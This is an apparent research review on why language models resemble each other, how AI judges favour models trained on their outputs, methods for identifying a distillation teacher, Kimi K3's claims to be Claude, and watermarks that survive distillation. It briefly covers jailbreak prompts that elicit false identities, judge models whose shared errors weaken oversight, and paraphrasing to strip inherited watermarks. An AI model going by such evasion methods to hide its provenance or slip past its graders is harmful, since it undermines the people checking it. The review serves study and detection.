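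Human answers are a better baseline. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies. They measured variability as 1 minus the cosine similarity between two respondents' answers.

| Test | Variability among models | Variability among people |
|---|---|---|
| List unusual uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
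| Write a chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as people, but as a group they were much more alike. The difference persisted when the researchers compared only one-word uses for an object (variability was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people), so sentence structure doesn't fully explain it. Telling the models in a system prompt to produce bold ideas, and promising $200 for the top score, raised their variability on the first test to 0.576, still well below people's.

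In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each, and compared the answers without using embeddings. Asked to name a tree, the models chose "oak" 95% of the time. Asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 20 of the categories, earlier research had recorded people's first answers. The most common answer took an average of 69% of the models' choices but only 36% of people's. This difference isn't just due to each model repeating itself, because it remained when each model had one vote. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer then took 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's. The procedures differed, since the people, who were US undergraduates in about 2004, had each listed several examples. A broader group would probably have varied more.

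Models differ more in how they phrase their ideas. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, using this scale:

normalised similarity = (random distance − between-model distance) / (random distance − within-model distance)

Random distance is the average distance between answers drawn from all prompts and models. A score of 1 means answers from two different models differ no more than answers from the same model. The score was 0.905 for embeddings, 0.341 for overlap in word sequences, 0.115 for how answers opened and 0.101 for how they closed. The scale makes embeddings look especially uniform because answers to unrelated prompts are far apart in meaning. The raw embedding distance between models (0.176) was still 74% larger than within a model (0.101).

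### Whether models are becoming more alike

How much more alike different companies' models have become depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models listed unusual uses for objects, the average embedding distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang's 100 queries, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

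Qiu's team found that model families diverged in other respects. They compared one model per year, from 2024 to 2026, from each of five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite). The embedding distance between families fell by 10%, in line with Patel's result. But the families moved 9.6% further apart on a measure that matches answers sentence by sentence, and the difference in how they ended their answers grew by 169%. Families diverged on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly between them. Within models, answers became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed. A user might therefore see less variety from one assistant while finding different assistants easier to tell apart.

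Models from different companies have also changed in different directions. Parikh scored each model by how improbable its one-word answers were, given the other models' answers. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave increasingly common answers. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the most conventional answers of all 105 models, but the later Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 were less conventional. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 stayed closer to the consensus. Parikh found no clear overall trend among models of similar size.

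### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right on about 640 questions and both wrong on about 40. If they choose among the three wrong options at random, they will give the same wrong answer to about 13 of those 40. They will therefore agree on about 653 questions, or 65%, by chance.

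Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA. The full version uses each model's probabilities for all the options. If only the chosen answers are available, and every question has k options, it becomes:

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

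Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. CAPA is 0 when the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 when they always agree. The same observed agreement of 80% can mean very different things:

| Accuracy of each model | Agreement by chance | CAPA if the models agree on 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 65.3% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 81.3% | −0.07 |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. Suppose the two 80% models are both right on 720 questions and both wrong on 120, and give the same wrong answer to 80 of those. Kim's measure is 80/120, or 67%, compared with 33% by chance. CAPA is 0.42, and it also reflects that the models failed on the same questions three times as often as independent models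 would.

Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. In the smaller set, pairs from the same company agreed only 2.2 percentage points more often. Accuracy mattered more. By Kim's regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair.

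Using CAPA, Goel's team also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band.

Both baselines assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. If one option reflects a common misconception, models with nothing else in common will agree on it more often than the baselines predict. These comparisons include no human mistakes, so they don't show whether models share more errors with each other than people do.

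### What could cause the resemblance

Different developers may use the same teacher models, train on the same web text or apply similar preference training, which rewards answers that people or judge models prefer. Better models may also agree more because they are more often correct.

Convergence on correct answers explains much of the raw agreement on tests, but it can't explain why models choose "oak", since any tree would be correct. It could also explain some of the apparent shared mistakes, because accurate models will agree on the true answer and be marked wrong where a test's answer key is wrong. This would produce more "shared errors" among the best models, as both studies found, but neither the correction for chance nor Kim's measure can detect when this happens.

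If shared web data is responsible, models should already tend towards the same answers before post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked three base models to complete metaphors. The answers varied with a plain prompt, but when the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's reply might, each model mostly repeated a few metaphors. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

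Parikh's results also point to pre-training. When base models ranked the census's leading answers in each category, they put the overall favourite first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. But models don't simply repeat the most common words. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", yet when models named a vegetable, only 4 of 828 answers were "potato".

Developers also use overlapping training data. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of models' legal judgements, names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as one likely cause of their similarity. But the base models in these experiments are recent enough that their training data may include chatbot output from the web. Their shared favourites could come from human writing, from other models or from both. Repeating the tests on base models whose data predates ChatGPT would help distinguish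 these sources.

Fine-tuning then makes the favourite answers much more common. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer in the census rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after fine-tuning on example answers. All later training raised it only to 57%. "Serendipity" never appeared in 199 attempts with the base model, but it made up 14% of the fine-tuned model's answers.

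This increase can occur without a teacher that favours the same answers. Fortier's team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that Claude had written on other topics. None of the examples contained the comparisons the model later favoured, so it must have learned them earlier. Adding one example of a topic's most common comparison raised that comparison's share to 48–92%, depending on the topic. Adding one example of an odd comparison, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

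Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies convergence but doesn't introduce it. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, because the model learned an odd comparison for time after training on five to seven copies of the example. A dataset with millions of answers from one teacher model could repeat that teacher's most common comparisons far more often than that.

The best evidence that shared teachers can make models alike comes from controlled training, in Sun's experiments on style and the particle-physics experiment on mistakes. But these experiments don't measure how much of the resemblance between commercial models comes from distillation. Goel's team excluded pairs of models from the same developer partly to avoid the effects of distillation, but two developers could still have used the same teacher. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that hidden distillation could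 affect the trend they report.

The evidence on preference training is mixed. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning on example answers to 0.172 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so overlapping data may have contributed. Parikh found that these later stages made little difference to one-word answers, and in Tülu they slightly reduced conformity. Preference training may therefore make longer answers more alike without changing one-word answers.

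Post-training can also increase variety. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3.2's one-word answers were far less conventional. Much of the difference disappeared when Parikh requested the most probable answer each time, so the main change was that V3.2 gave its less likely answers more often. Pre-training seems to supply many of the answers that models share, and post-training largely determines how often a model gives them.

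### How AI judges can reward resemblance

Developers often use the same model, or two closely related ones, to write training data and to judge the model trained on it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a judge favours its own students, the models trained on its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two base models on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, with the two teachers of each pair as judges.

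Their preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. For each student, they calculated:

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

The score is the average of this figure for the two students. If each student gets a 60% win rate from its own teacher and 40% from the other teacher, the score is 20%.

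| Teachers acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The measure detects only differences between two judges, so it would miss a preference that both share. The near-zero scores in the last row therefore don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are impartial.

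The judges did not seem able to identify their own students' answers. When asked to, they did about as well as guessing, while a trained classifier told the three teachers' students apart 82.4% of the time. Style and formatting seem to explain part of the bias. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. The rewriting model could add its own style, so these figures don't exactly isolate the effect of each feature.

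The training method also affected the score. In the Mistral test with GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing the training text. The score rose with the share of teacher-written text in the data, and there was no clear threshold below which the bias disappeared.

Preference leakage can encourage convergence if many developers rely on the same judge. A student that writes like the judge gets a higher score, so its developer may keep the data that made it write that way. Reinforcement learning with that judge would also push the student toward the judge's style. Li and colleagues measured the biased scores but not this later selection, so the effect on released models is still an inference. Jiang and colleagues found a related problem in reward models, which score answers during training. The models' scores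 matched human ratings less well when people considered several answers about equally good. Training on such scores could favour one answer where people would accept many.

A judge model from another company may not be independent of the model it grades. Goel and colleagues found that nine judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Checking the judge against people's decisions can reduce the bias. When Li's team adjusted GPT-4's judgements using a separate set of examples, the gap between its errors for and against models trained on its output fell from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

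## Identifying the teacher from the student's outputs

Models that never trained on each other's text can still give similar answers, so resemblance alone doesn't show which model taught a student. An investigator needs to find something in the student's outputs that training on one candidate teacher's text would explain better than training on the others'.

The task has two forms. In teacher identification, the investigator assumes that one model on a list taught the student and picks the likeliest. In distillation detection, the investigator decides whether any model on the list taught the student. Detection is harder because one candidate always scores highest, even if the student had no teacher. The investigator therefore also needs a threshold that separates the effects of distillation from ordinary resemblance. The most impressive accuracy figures are for identification, although an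 accusation of copying depends on detection.

### Words, grammar and family trees

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that checking which candidate's answers most resemble the student's hardly helps to identify the teacher. They had five teachers (two Llama 3 models, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B) summarise documents, answer questions and follow general instructions, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on each teacher's answers. On one set of science questions, the answers from the smaller Llama's student were closer in meaning to the larger Llama's (a similarity score of 0.71) than to those of its real teacher (0.65). Classifiers that used only similarity scores averaged about 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

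Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, was no more reliable. Gemma assigned much higher perplexity to film-review summaries written by its own student, although a teacher would be expected to assign its student's text low perplexity.

Grammar worked better. A part-of-speech template is a sequence of word classes, so "the old dog slept" and "a new law passed" share the template determiner, adjective, noun, verb. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by the 50 most common four-word templates in the teachers' texts. On the students' texts, it picked the right teacher 51 to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier based on word sequences scored 44 to 68%, so the advantage of grammar was fairly small. For some datasets, the paper's running text gives figures that differ from these by up to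 eight points.

Wadhwa and colleagues say the practical value of such accuracies is unclear. Combining many texts from one student should help identify the teacher if the classifier's errors are scattered, but not if it consistently mistakes one teacher for another, as might happen with two Llama models.

Researchers have also tried to score how heavily a model was distilled without looking for one particular teacher. One score measures how closely the model's answers match those of a reference model such as GPT-4o. Another counts how often the model gives a false identity when asked who built it in a jailbreak prompt, which is meant to override its normal behaviour. These scores are easy to collect for commercial models but hard to check, because developers seldom publish their training data. A high similarity score could also come from both models having trained on the same web text, and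 a jailbreak that asks for role-play may produce a false name that the model would not otherwise give.

Sam Paech, the lead author of *Antislop*, draws family trees of language models based on the words they over-use. Paech treats each word or phrase as a trait that a model has or lacks, much as a biologist records mutations. Software from evolutionary biology then searches for the tree that explains the traits with the fewest changes. In 2025 Paech used this kind of word comparison to argue that DeepSeek had probably switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's when it trained an updated version of R1.

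Critics have called such word tests naive. The biological analogy has important limits, since a model can learn from several teachers at once and unrelated models can pick up the same phrase from the web. The software also draws a tree from any table of traits, whether or not one model descends from another. A sudden change in a model's characteristic words is a reasonable clue that its training data changed, but it doesn't identify the new source. Building trees for students whose teachers are known would show how often the branches are wrong.

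### When the student's weights are public

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an investigator can download the student but can only query the candidate teachers. The method generates inputs on which the student gives confident outputs. It then sends these inputs to every candidate and picks the one whose outputs are closest to the student's.

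The researchers tested this only on image models. With 100 inputs, their two scoring methods identified the right teacher out of four candidates for 87% and 89% of small image classifiers. On a harder set of images with three candidates, the methods were right 75% and 79% of the time. For ten public text-to-image models, the better method was always right with 50 or more inputs.

A version of the detection method was also tested on 30 pairs of text-to-image models, ten of them true teacher–student pairs. It classified 86% correctly with 50 inputs and 80% with 100. Answering "no" for every pair would have been right 67% of the time.

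Another of their experiments is more relevant to language models, which rarely learn from one teacher alone. The researchers trained image classifiers on a mixture of correct labels and a teacher's outputs, and varied the weight on the teacher. When the teacher had less than half the weight, the method failed because the student could be at least as close to an independently trained model with the same architecture as to its teacher. A commercial language model that gets a small part of its training from Claude could be equally hard to trace this way, although the exact threshold for image classifiers won't carry over.

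### Comparing the student with an earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how the student changed during training. They need a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the student that had not learned from any of the candidates. They collect each candidate's answers to a set of prompts and calculate:

score = reference's loss on the candidate's text − student's loss on the same text

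The loss is the average −log p per token, so a high score means that the later version assigns the candidate's text a much higher probability than the earlier version does. The method needs token probabilities from the student and the reference, but only text from the candidates.

Invented numbers show why the reference matters:

| Candidate | Student's loss | Reference's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
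| A | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

B is more likely to be the teacher, because the student's loss is much further below the reference model's on B's text than on A's. An investigator who looked only at the student's losses would choose A, whose text has the lower loss. But the reference model's loss on A's text is almost as low, so training on that text probably didn't cause the student's low loss.

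The researchers first trained students themselves, so they knew each one's teacher. They distilled four small models from Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B on maths and reasoning prompts, and kept the 19 students that had improved. They then tested each student with prompts from a dataset it hadn't trained on and added a fourth candidate teacher. The method identified the right teacher for all 19. Using the student's loss alone, without the reference, identified the right teacher for under a third of Llama's students and for none of the others. In one series of checks, the method was right after the student had trained on only 32 examples.

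The method was less reliable when the teacher's training answers followed special instructions that the investigator didn't know about. When Llama was the teacher, the method correctly identified it for two of four such students. Showing the candidates a few of the student's own answers first, so that their new answers would follow a similar format, raised this to three.

The reference model also has to suit the student. For an instruction-tuned Llama student taught by GPT-OSS, identification accuracy was 100% with an instruction-tuned reference and 0% with a base model. With a base model as the reference, the effects of ordinary assistant training probably look like a teacher's influence.

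### Seven real models and the missing traces

Rawat's team then tested DeepSeek's six published R1 students and s1.1-32B, a model that other researchers had trained on R1's answers. The method ranked DeepSeek-R1 first among ten candidate teachers for all seven students, with both sets of test prompts. This is good evidence that the method can work on models whose training its users didn't control. But all seven students had the same teacher, and R1 writes very long reasoning traces, so the result doesn't show that other teachers would be as easy to identify.

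When given only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, the method picked R1 for none of the seven students. R1 won 0.5% of the individual comparisons, compared with 10% expected by chance. This is likely because the students had learned mainly from the traces. R1's answers to one set of prompts averaged 5,086 words with the reasoning and 284 without it. Other models' long reasoning would then look more like what the students had learned than R1's short answers did.

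Teacher identification doesn't always require reasoning traces, though. Llama 3.3 70B writes none, and the method identified it as the teacher of all seven of its students. The investigator probably needs to see the same kind of text the student trained on. This is a problem for disputes about closed models that hide their reasoning or show only a summary. If the distiller also saw only summaries, comparing summaries might still work, but the R1 experiment doesn't test that.

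### Deciding whether there was any teacher

Rawat and colleagues report distillation when the highest average score exceeds the second-highest by more than a set threshold, because a real teacher should stand out. They tested every student twice with each set of prompts, once with its teacher on the list and once without, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Models used to set the threshold | Models tested | Accuracy |
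|---|---|---|
| All 19 controlled students | The same 19 | 85.5% |
| All 19 controlled students | The seven real models | 53.6% |
| Controlled students from three base models | Students from the fourth | 82.9% |
| Controlled students of two teachers | Students of the third | 60.5% |
| Six of the real models | The seventh | 92.9% |

A threshold worked fairly well on new students if their teacher had appeared in the calibration data. It worked much less well when the suspected teacher was not in that data, because teachers leave signals of very different strengths.

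The researchers' final, stricter test requires the gap to exceed the threshold by more than chance would explain and both sets of prompts to point to the same teacher. Using thresholds set on the other real models, this test detected R1's influence in six of the seven. It made no false identifications after the researchers removed R1 from the list. In the controlled experiments, however, it detected Llama in only one of seven students. When the threshold came from other teachers and the real teacher was missing from the list, it identified the wrong model as the teacher for five of 19 students.

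### Three models with disputed or unknown teachers

Rawat's team also applied the method to models whose teachers are not public. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with QwQ-32B-Preview as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 stood out clearly on both sets of prompts. The release dates fit, since the preview came out in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and the final QwQ-32B in March. This is the strongest of the three cases because the reference is a recent version of the same model.

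OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers for DeepSeek-R1. The reference model was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is much smaller and older, so it differs from R1 in many ways besides any distillation. OpenAI employs one of the study's authors, provided some of the study's funding and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

The researchers looked for a second sign that a model had learned from o1, which uses unusual typographic characters more often than other models do. They scored o1's answers in two forms, one with these characters intact and one with each replaced by a plain code. Students they had trained on o1's answers preferred the intact form by 0.057 to 0.073, while models not expected to have learned from o1 reached at most 0.037. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.937, nearly 13 times the highest figure for a known student. Part of that gap may arise because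 the old reference model handles special characters poorly. The researchers treat this test as a cue, not as proof.

The method can mislead without a good reference model, as the test of GPT-OSS-120B shows. OpenAI has published no close predecessor, so the team used GPT-2 XL from 2019 as the reference. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as possible teachers, and o1 ranked low. This ranking does not establish that OpenAI trained its model on DeepSeek's text. The researchers point out that o1 may have influenced all three models, and that the method underrates o1 because its full reasoning is hidden.

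The choice of reference would also matter for a test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. An earlier Kimi model seems the natural reference, but if Moonshot had already trained that model on Claude's text, the comparison would show only what K3 learned from Claude afterwards.

### Greenblatt's probes of Kimi K3

When a student says it is Claude, this seems to show that Claude was its teacher, and checking for the claim requires no access to the student's weights. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined such claims from Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Berczi and Kim describe the results in *Unprompted, Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude in 40% of direct queries*. K3 reportedly claimed to be Claude in seven of 48 answers. Greenblatt put the same kind of identity questions to a Qwen model and a GPT model for comparison, and neither claimed to be Claude in 48 answers.

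The comparison shows that recent web data doesn't make every model call itself Claude. It is weaker evidence of how often an undistilled model would do so. Zero claims to be Claude in 48 independent answers are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and Alibaba and OpenAI may have trained their models more firmly to give their own names.

Most of K3's false claims came in response to one phrasing of the question, so its overall rate depends heavily on how often a tester uses that phrasing. This may help explain why Berczi and Kim first measured a rate of 40%, while a user quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Kimi K3* put it at one in ten. The server change that Berczi and Kim suspect could also have contributed.

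Greenblatt's most distinctive evidence came from prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. When prefilled, K3 produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Software uses these strings to request a particular version of Claude, but Claude models never give them when describing themselves. K3 therefore can't have learned to identify itself this way just by copying Claude's descriptions of itself in chats.

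The identifiers may come from a collection of Claude's answers with the identifier attached to each, as in records from Anthropic's API. They may also come from public code, because programmers write the same strings into software that calls Claude. Public code also contains many OpenAI identifiers, but K3 reportedly produced only Claude's, so the labelled answers are somewhat more likely to be the source. Someone other than Moonshot could have collected those answers and posted them online.

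According to Berczi and Kim's post, Greenblatt found that K3 described its values in Claude-like terms, but its hidden reasoning was closer in style to that of OpenAI's reasoning models. When the reasoning mentioned a creator that K3 should avoid claiming, that creator was OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. If Moonshot, like many developers, trained its model to deny being ChatGPT, K3's answers could reveal one teacher's name but not another's.

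Another user quoted by thezvi read K3's reasoning differently, and thought it resembled Claude's because it tended to end with decisions about formatting. The same article quotes the researcher Jan Betley, who found that K3 gave a lower probability of an AI bubble bursting when the question involved investing in Anthropic, and that Claude does the same. K3 can show this bias without naming itself, but the bias may still follow from a mistaken identity, since models tend to favour whatever name they have.

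Even if Claude was one of K3's teachers, these probes can't show how much K3 learned from it. thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but is far from the whole explanation. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that distilling closed American models contributed relatively little, if anything.

### What a confession is worth

The weight of an identity claim depends on how often a model would make the same claim without having been distilled. Bayes' rule expresses this as:

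odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim | distilled) / P(claim | not distilled)

The numbers in this example are invented. Before testing a model, an investigator estimates a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that its developer deliberately trained it on Claude's outputs. The model then calls itself Claude at least once during a fixed test.

| Situation | P(claim) if distilled | P(claim) if not distilled | Ratio | Probability of distillation after the claim |
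|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Claude text on the web | 60% | 2% | 30 | 88% |
| Much Claude text on the web | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| Much Claude text on the web, and distillers replace Claude's name in their data | 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% |

When the web contains little Claude text, a model's claim to be Claude is strong evidence that it was trained on Claude's outputs. More Claude text on the web weakens that evidence because undistilled models start to make the same claim, even though distilled models make it as often as before. In the last row, the claim is no evidence of distillation. Distilled models still have some chance of making it there, because a student can learn to call itself Claude from Claude's prose even after a filter has removed the name.

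Repeating the test doesn't solve this problem, because ten answers from one model are not independent evidence about its training. If they were, a ratio of 2 for each answer would multiply the odds by 1,024. A model that learned from web text to call itself Claude may do so every time it is asked. Asking more times gives a better estimate of how often the model makes the claim, but doesn't show where it learned to make it.

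Claude's dated identifiers may be better evidence than the name because they are rarer. If 20% of distilled models but only 1% of others produced them, seeing one would multiply the odds of distillation by 20 and raise the investigator's probability from 20% to 83%. Their weight as evidence depends on how many models trained on ordinary public code also produce them, and two comparison models are too few to establish that.

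Surveys give only a rough idea of the rates to use. ZenMux's *Data Explorer* reports that 8.2% of 50,700 answers from 48 models, in ten languages, named a company other than the model's developer. The probability that an undistilled model will call itself Claude may be quite different, because the survey figure covers every company's name and some of the 48 models may have been distilled. The figure is also a rate per answer, while the example uses the probability of at least one such claim in a whole test. A better estimate would come from training the same base model with and without Claude's outputs, then asking both versions the same questions.

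*Some models don't identify with their official name* records Claude Sonnet 4.6 claiming, in Chinese, to be DeepSeek. An investigator who treats Kimi's claim to be Claude as proof that Kimi was distilled from Claude should explain why Sonnet's claim doesn't also prove that it was distilled from DeepSeek.

### Other ways to get the wrong teacher

Two models trained on the same teacher's outputs can be mistaken for teacher and student. If two companies each train a model on GPT-4o's answers, the models will resemble each other even though neither was trained on the other's outputs. Release dates can rule out one direction of copying, but not a common source. Using a reference model removes similarities that existed before the reference was trained, but not those that both models acquired later.

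The list of candidates may also leave out the real teacher, which might be an unreleased model, an older version that is no longer available or a mixture of several models. Most of these methods will then return the most closely related candidate or the one with the most similar style. Adding candidates helps, but nobody outside a company can list the internal models that might have written its data.

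Later training can hide a student's teacher or make a different model look like the teacher. Reinforcement learning can remove inherited phrases, and a little extra fine-tuning can teach a model its own name. A developer can also have one model write the data and a second rewrite it. Rawat and colleagues do not know whether their method would then identify the writer, the rewriter, some mixture or neither. A teacher's developer can try to keep the teacher identifiable by planting a signal in its outputs before a student trains on them.

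The investigator may not be testing the student at all, because a service can secretly forward requests to another company's model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot did this with Claude. The forwarded answers would sound like Claude and give its name, but they would not be evidence of what Kimi had learned. Forwarding is a poor explanation for K3's dated identifiers, because the real Claude doesn't describe itself that way. It also fits poorly with Berczi and Kim's style tests, in which K3 used Claude's characteristic honesty preface far less often than Claude did.

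An investigator can check a service by comparing its habits with earlier measurements of the model it claims to offer. *Kimi K2.5 Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026) records one-word answers to simple requests. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Kimi K2.5 answered 47 in 11 of 26 answers. It named teal as its favourite colour in 8 of 26, and its coin flips came up heads 94% of the time. A service with very different habits might be running another model, although a new version or a hidden system prompt could also change the answers. The check can also miss a service that answers simple questions with its own model and forwards only difficult programming tasks to another. If the developer has published the weights, the investigator can avoid the forwarding problem by running the model on separate hardware.

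## Watermarks that reveal training on a model's outputs

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers can't notice but someone with a secret key can detect. Developers mainly add watermarks to make AI-written text recognisable. But a model trained on watermarked text inherits a weak version of the pattern, so the key can also help identify which model wrote its training data.

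### How a text watermark works

*BiMark* (2025) describes a simple watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the secret key and the last few tokens to pick a random share γ of the vocabulary. It then makes these favoured tokens somewhat more likely. The favoured set changes with the preceding words, so it might include "grey" after "cold and" but not after "wet and".

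To check a passage, the key holder works out the favoured set at each position and counts how many of the T tokens belong to it. Text written without the key should contain about γT favoured tokens. If it contains g, the test statistic is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If the favoured set is always a quarter of the vocabulary, a 200-token passage would contain about 50 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A passage with 80 has a z-score of 4.9, which unmarked text would reach about once in two million passages.

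Google's SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, every candidate gets a score of 0 or 1, determined by the key and the preceding tokens, and the higher-scoring candidate wins. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey", and two candidates play a single round. If "grey" has the higher score, it wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. After other preceding words, "overcast" has the higher score, so neither word becomes more common overall. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a text. This average should be about 0.5 without a watermark and higher with one.

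Both methods work poorly when only one token can sensibly come next, as in much computer code, because the key then has almost no effect on which token is chosen.

### Why the student inherits the pattern

Distillation trains a student model to match its teacher's probabilities, and a watermark changes those probabilities. If a watermark makes the teacher write "grey" after "cold and" 75% of the time instead of 50%, the student will also move towards 75%, even without the watermark key.

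The student learns this lean only for word sequences that occur in its training data, because the favoured set after one sequence can't be predicted from the set after another. Its ordinary text therefore contains a slight excess of favoured tokens, which takes a lot of text to detect. If 26% of a student's tokens are favoured where chance predicts 25%, the z-score is only 0.3 for 200 tokens but 11 for 225,000.

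In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) measured how much watermarked text a student model's training data must contain before its use can be detected. They used Llama-2-chat-7B to generate 100,000 instructions with answers, with a watermark that favoured a quarter of the vocabulary, selected according to the previous two tokens. They then fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on datasets of equal size, with 0 to 100% of the text watermarked.

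The strength of the test depended on whether the teacher's owner had the student's weights or only API access, and on whether the owner had kept the text that the student trained on. An owner with the weights can feed marked text through the student and score the token it predicts at each position, while one with only API access has to ask the student questions and score its answers. The p-value is the probability that a student with no marked training text would score at least as high.

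| Access to the student | Owner kept the training text | Share of training text that was marked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| API only | yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | no | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| API only | no | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

The API tests scored 600,000 tokens, which took about 10,000 queries. Text the owner has kept helps detection even if most of it isn't in the student's training data. When 5% of the student's training text was watermarked and its weights were accessible, the p-value was still below 10⁻³⁰ with only a tenth of the kept text in the training data.

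These p-values are valid only if the test avoids counting the same evidence twice. The prompts contain marked text, and a student may copy phrases from them regardless of its training data. When Sander and colleagues ignored this problem, students with no marked training text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the API test, which would have been extremely strong but false evidence that they had trained on marked text. Sander and colleagues fixed the problem by scoring each token sequence only once and skipping those whose preceding words appeared in the prompt. The average then rose to 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

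How the student is trained also affects how detectable the watermark is. When all the training text was watermarked, raising the learning rate tenfold lowered the p-value from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸, while training with a form of LoRA raised it to 10⁻¹¹. The number of preceding tokens that determine the favoured set mattered even more. In a test on 30,000 tokens, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Longer sequences recur less often, so the student has less chance to learn what follows them, and a watermark that is easy to detect in the teacher's text can be hard to detect in the student.

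*TextSeal* (2026) extends the result to reasoning traces and to SynthID. Its student models trained on traces for problems they couldn't already solve, and they reliably picked up all three watermarks tested, each of which depended on three preceding tokens. The test required access to the students' weights. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses the same effect to test whether a model has trained on the questions of a watermarked benchmark.

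### Removing the mark

Rewriting the teacher's text before training is the most effective way to avoid inheriting its watermark. A paraphrase replaces many of the words the watermark key had influenced with words chosen by another model. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) examines this approach. According to *DITTO* (2025), paraphrasing largely erased the inherited signal, as did counteracting it while the student generated text.

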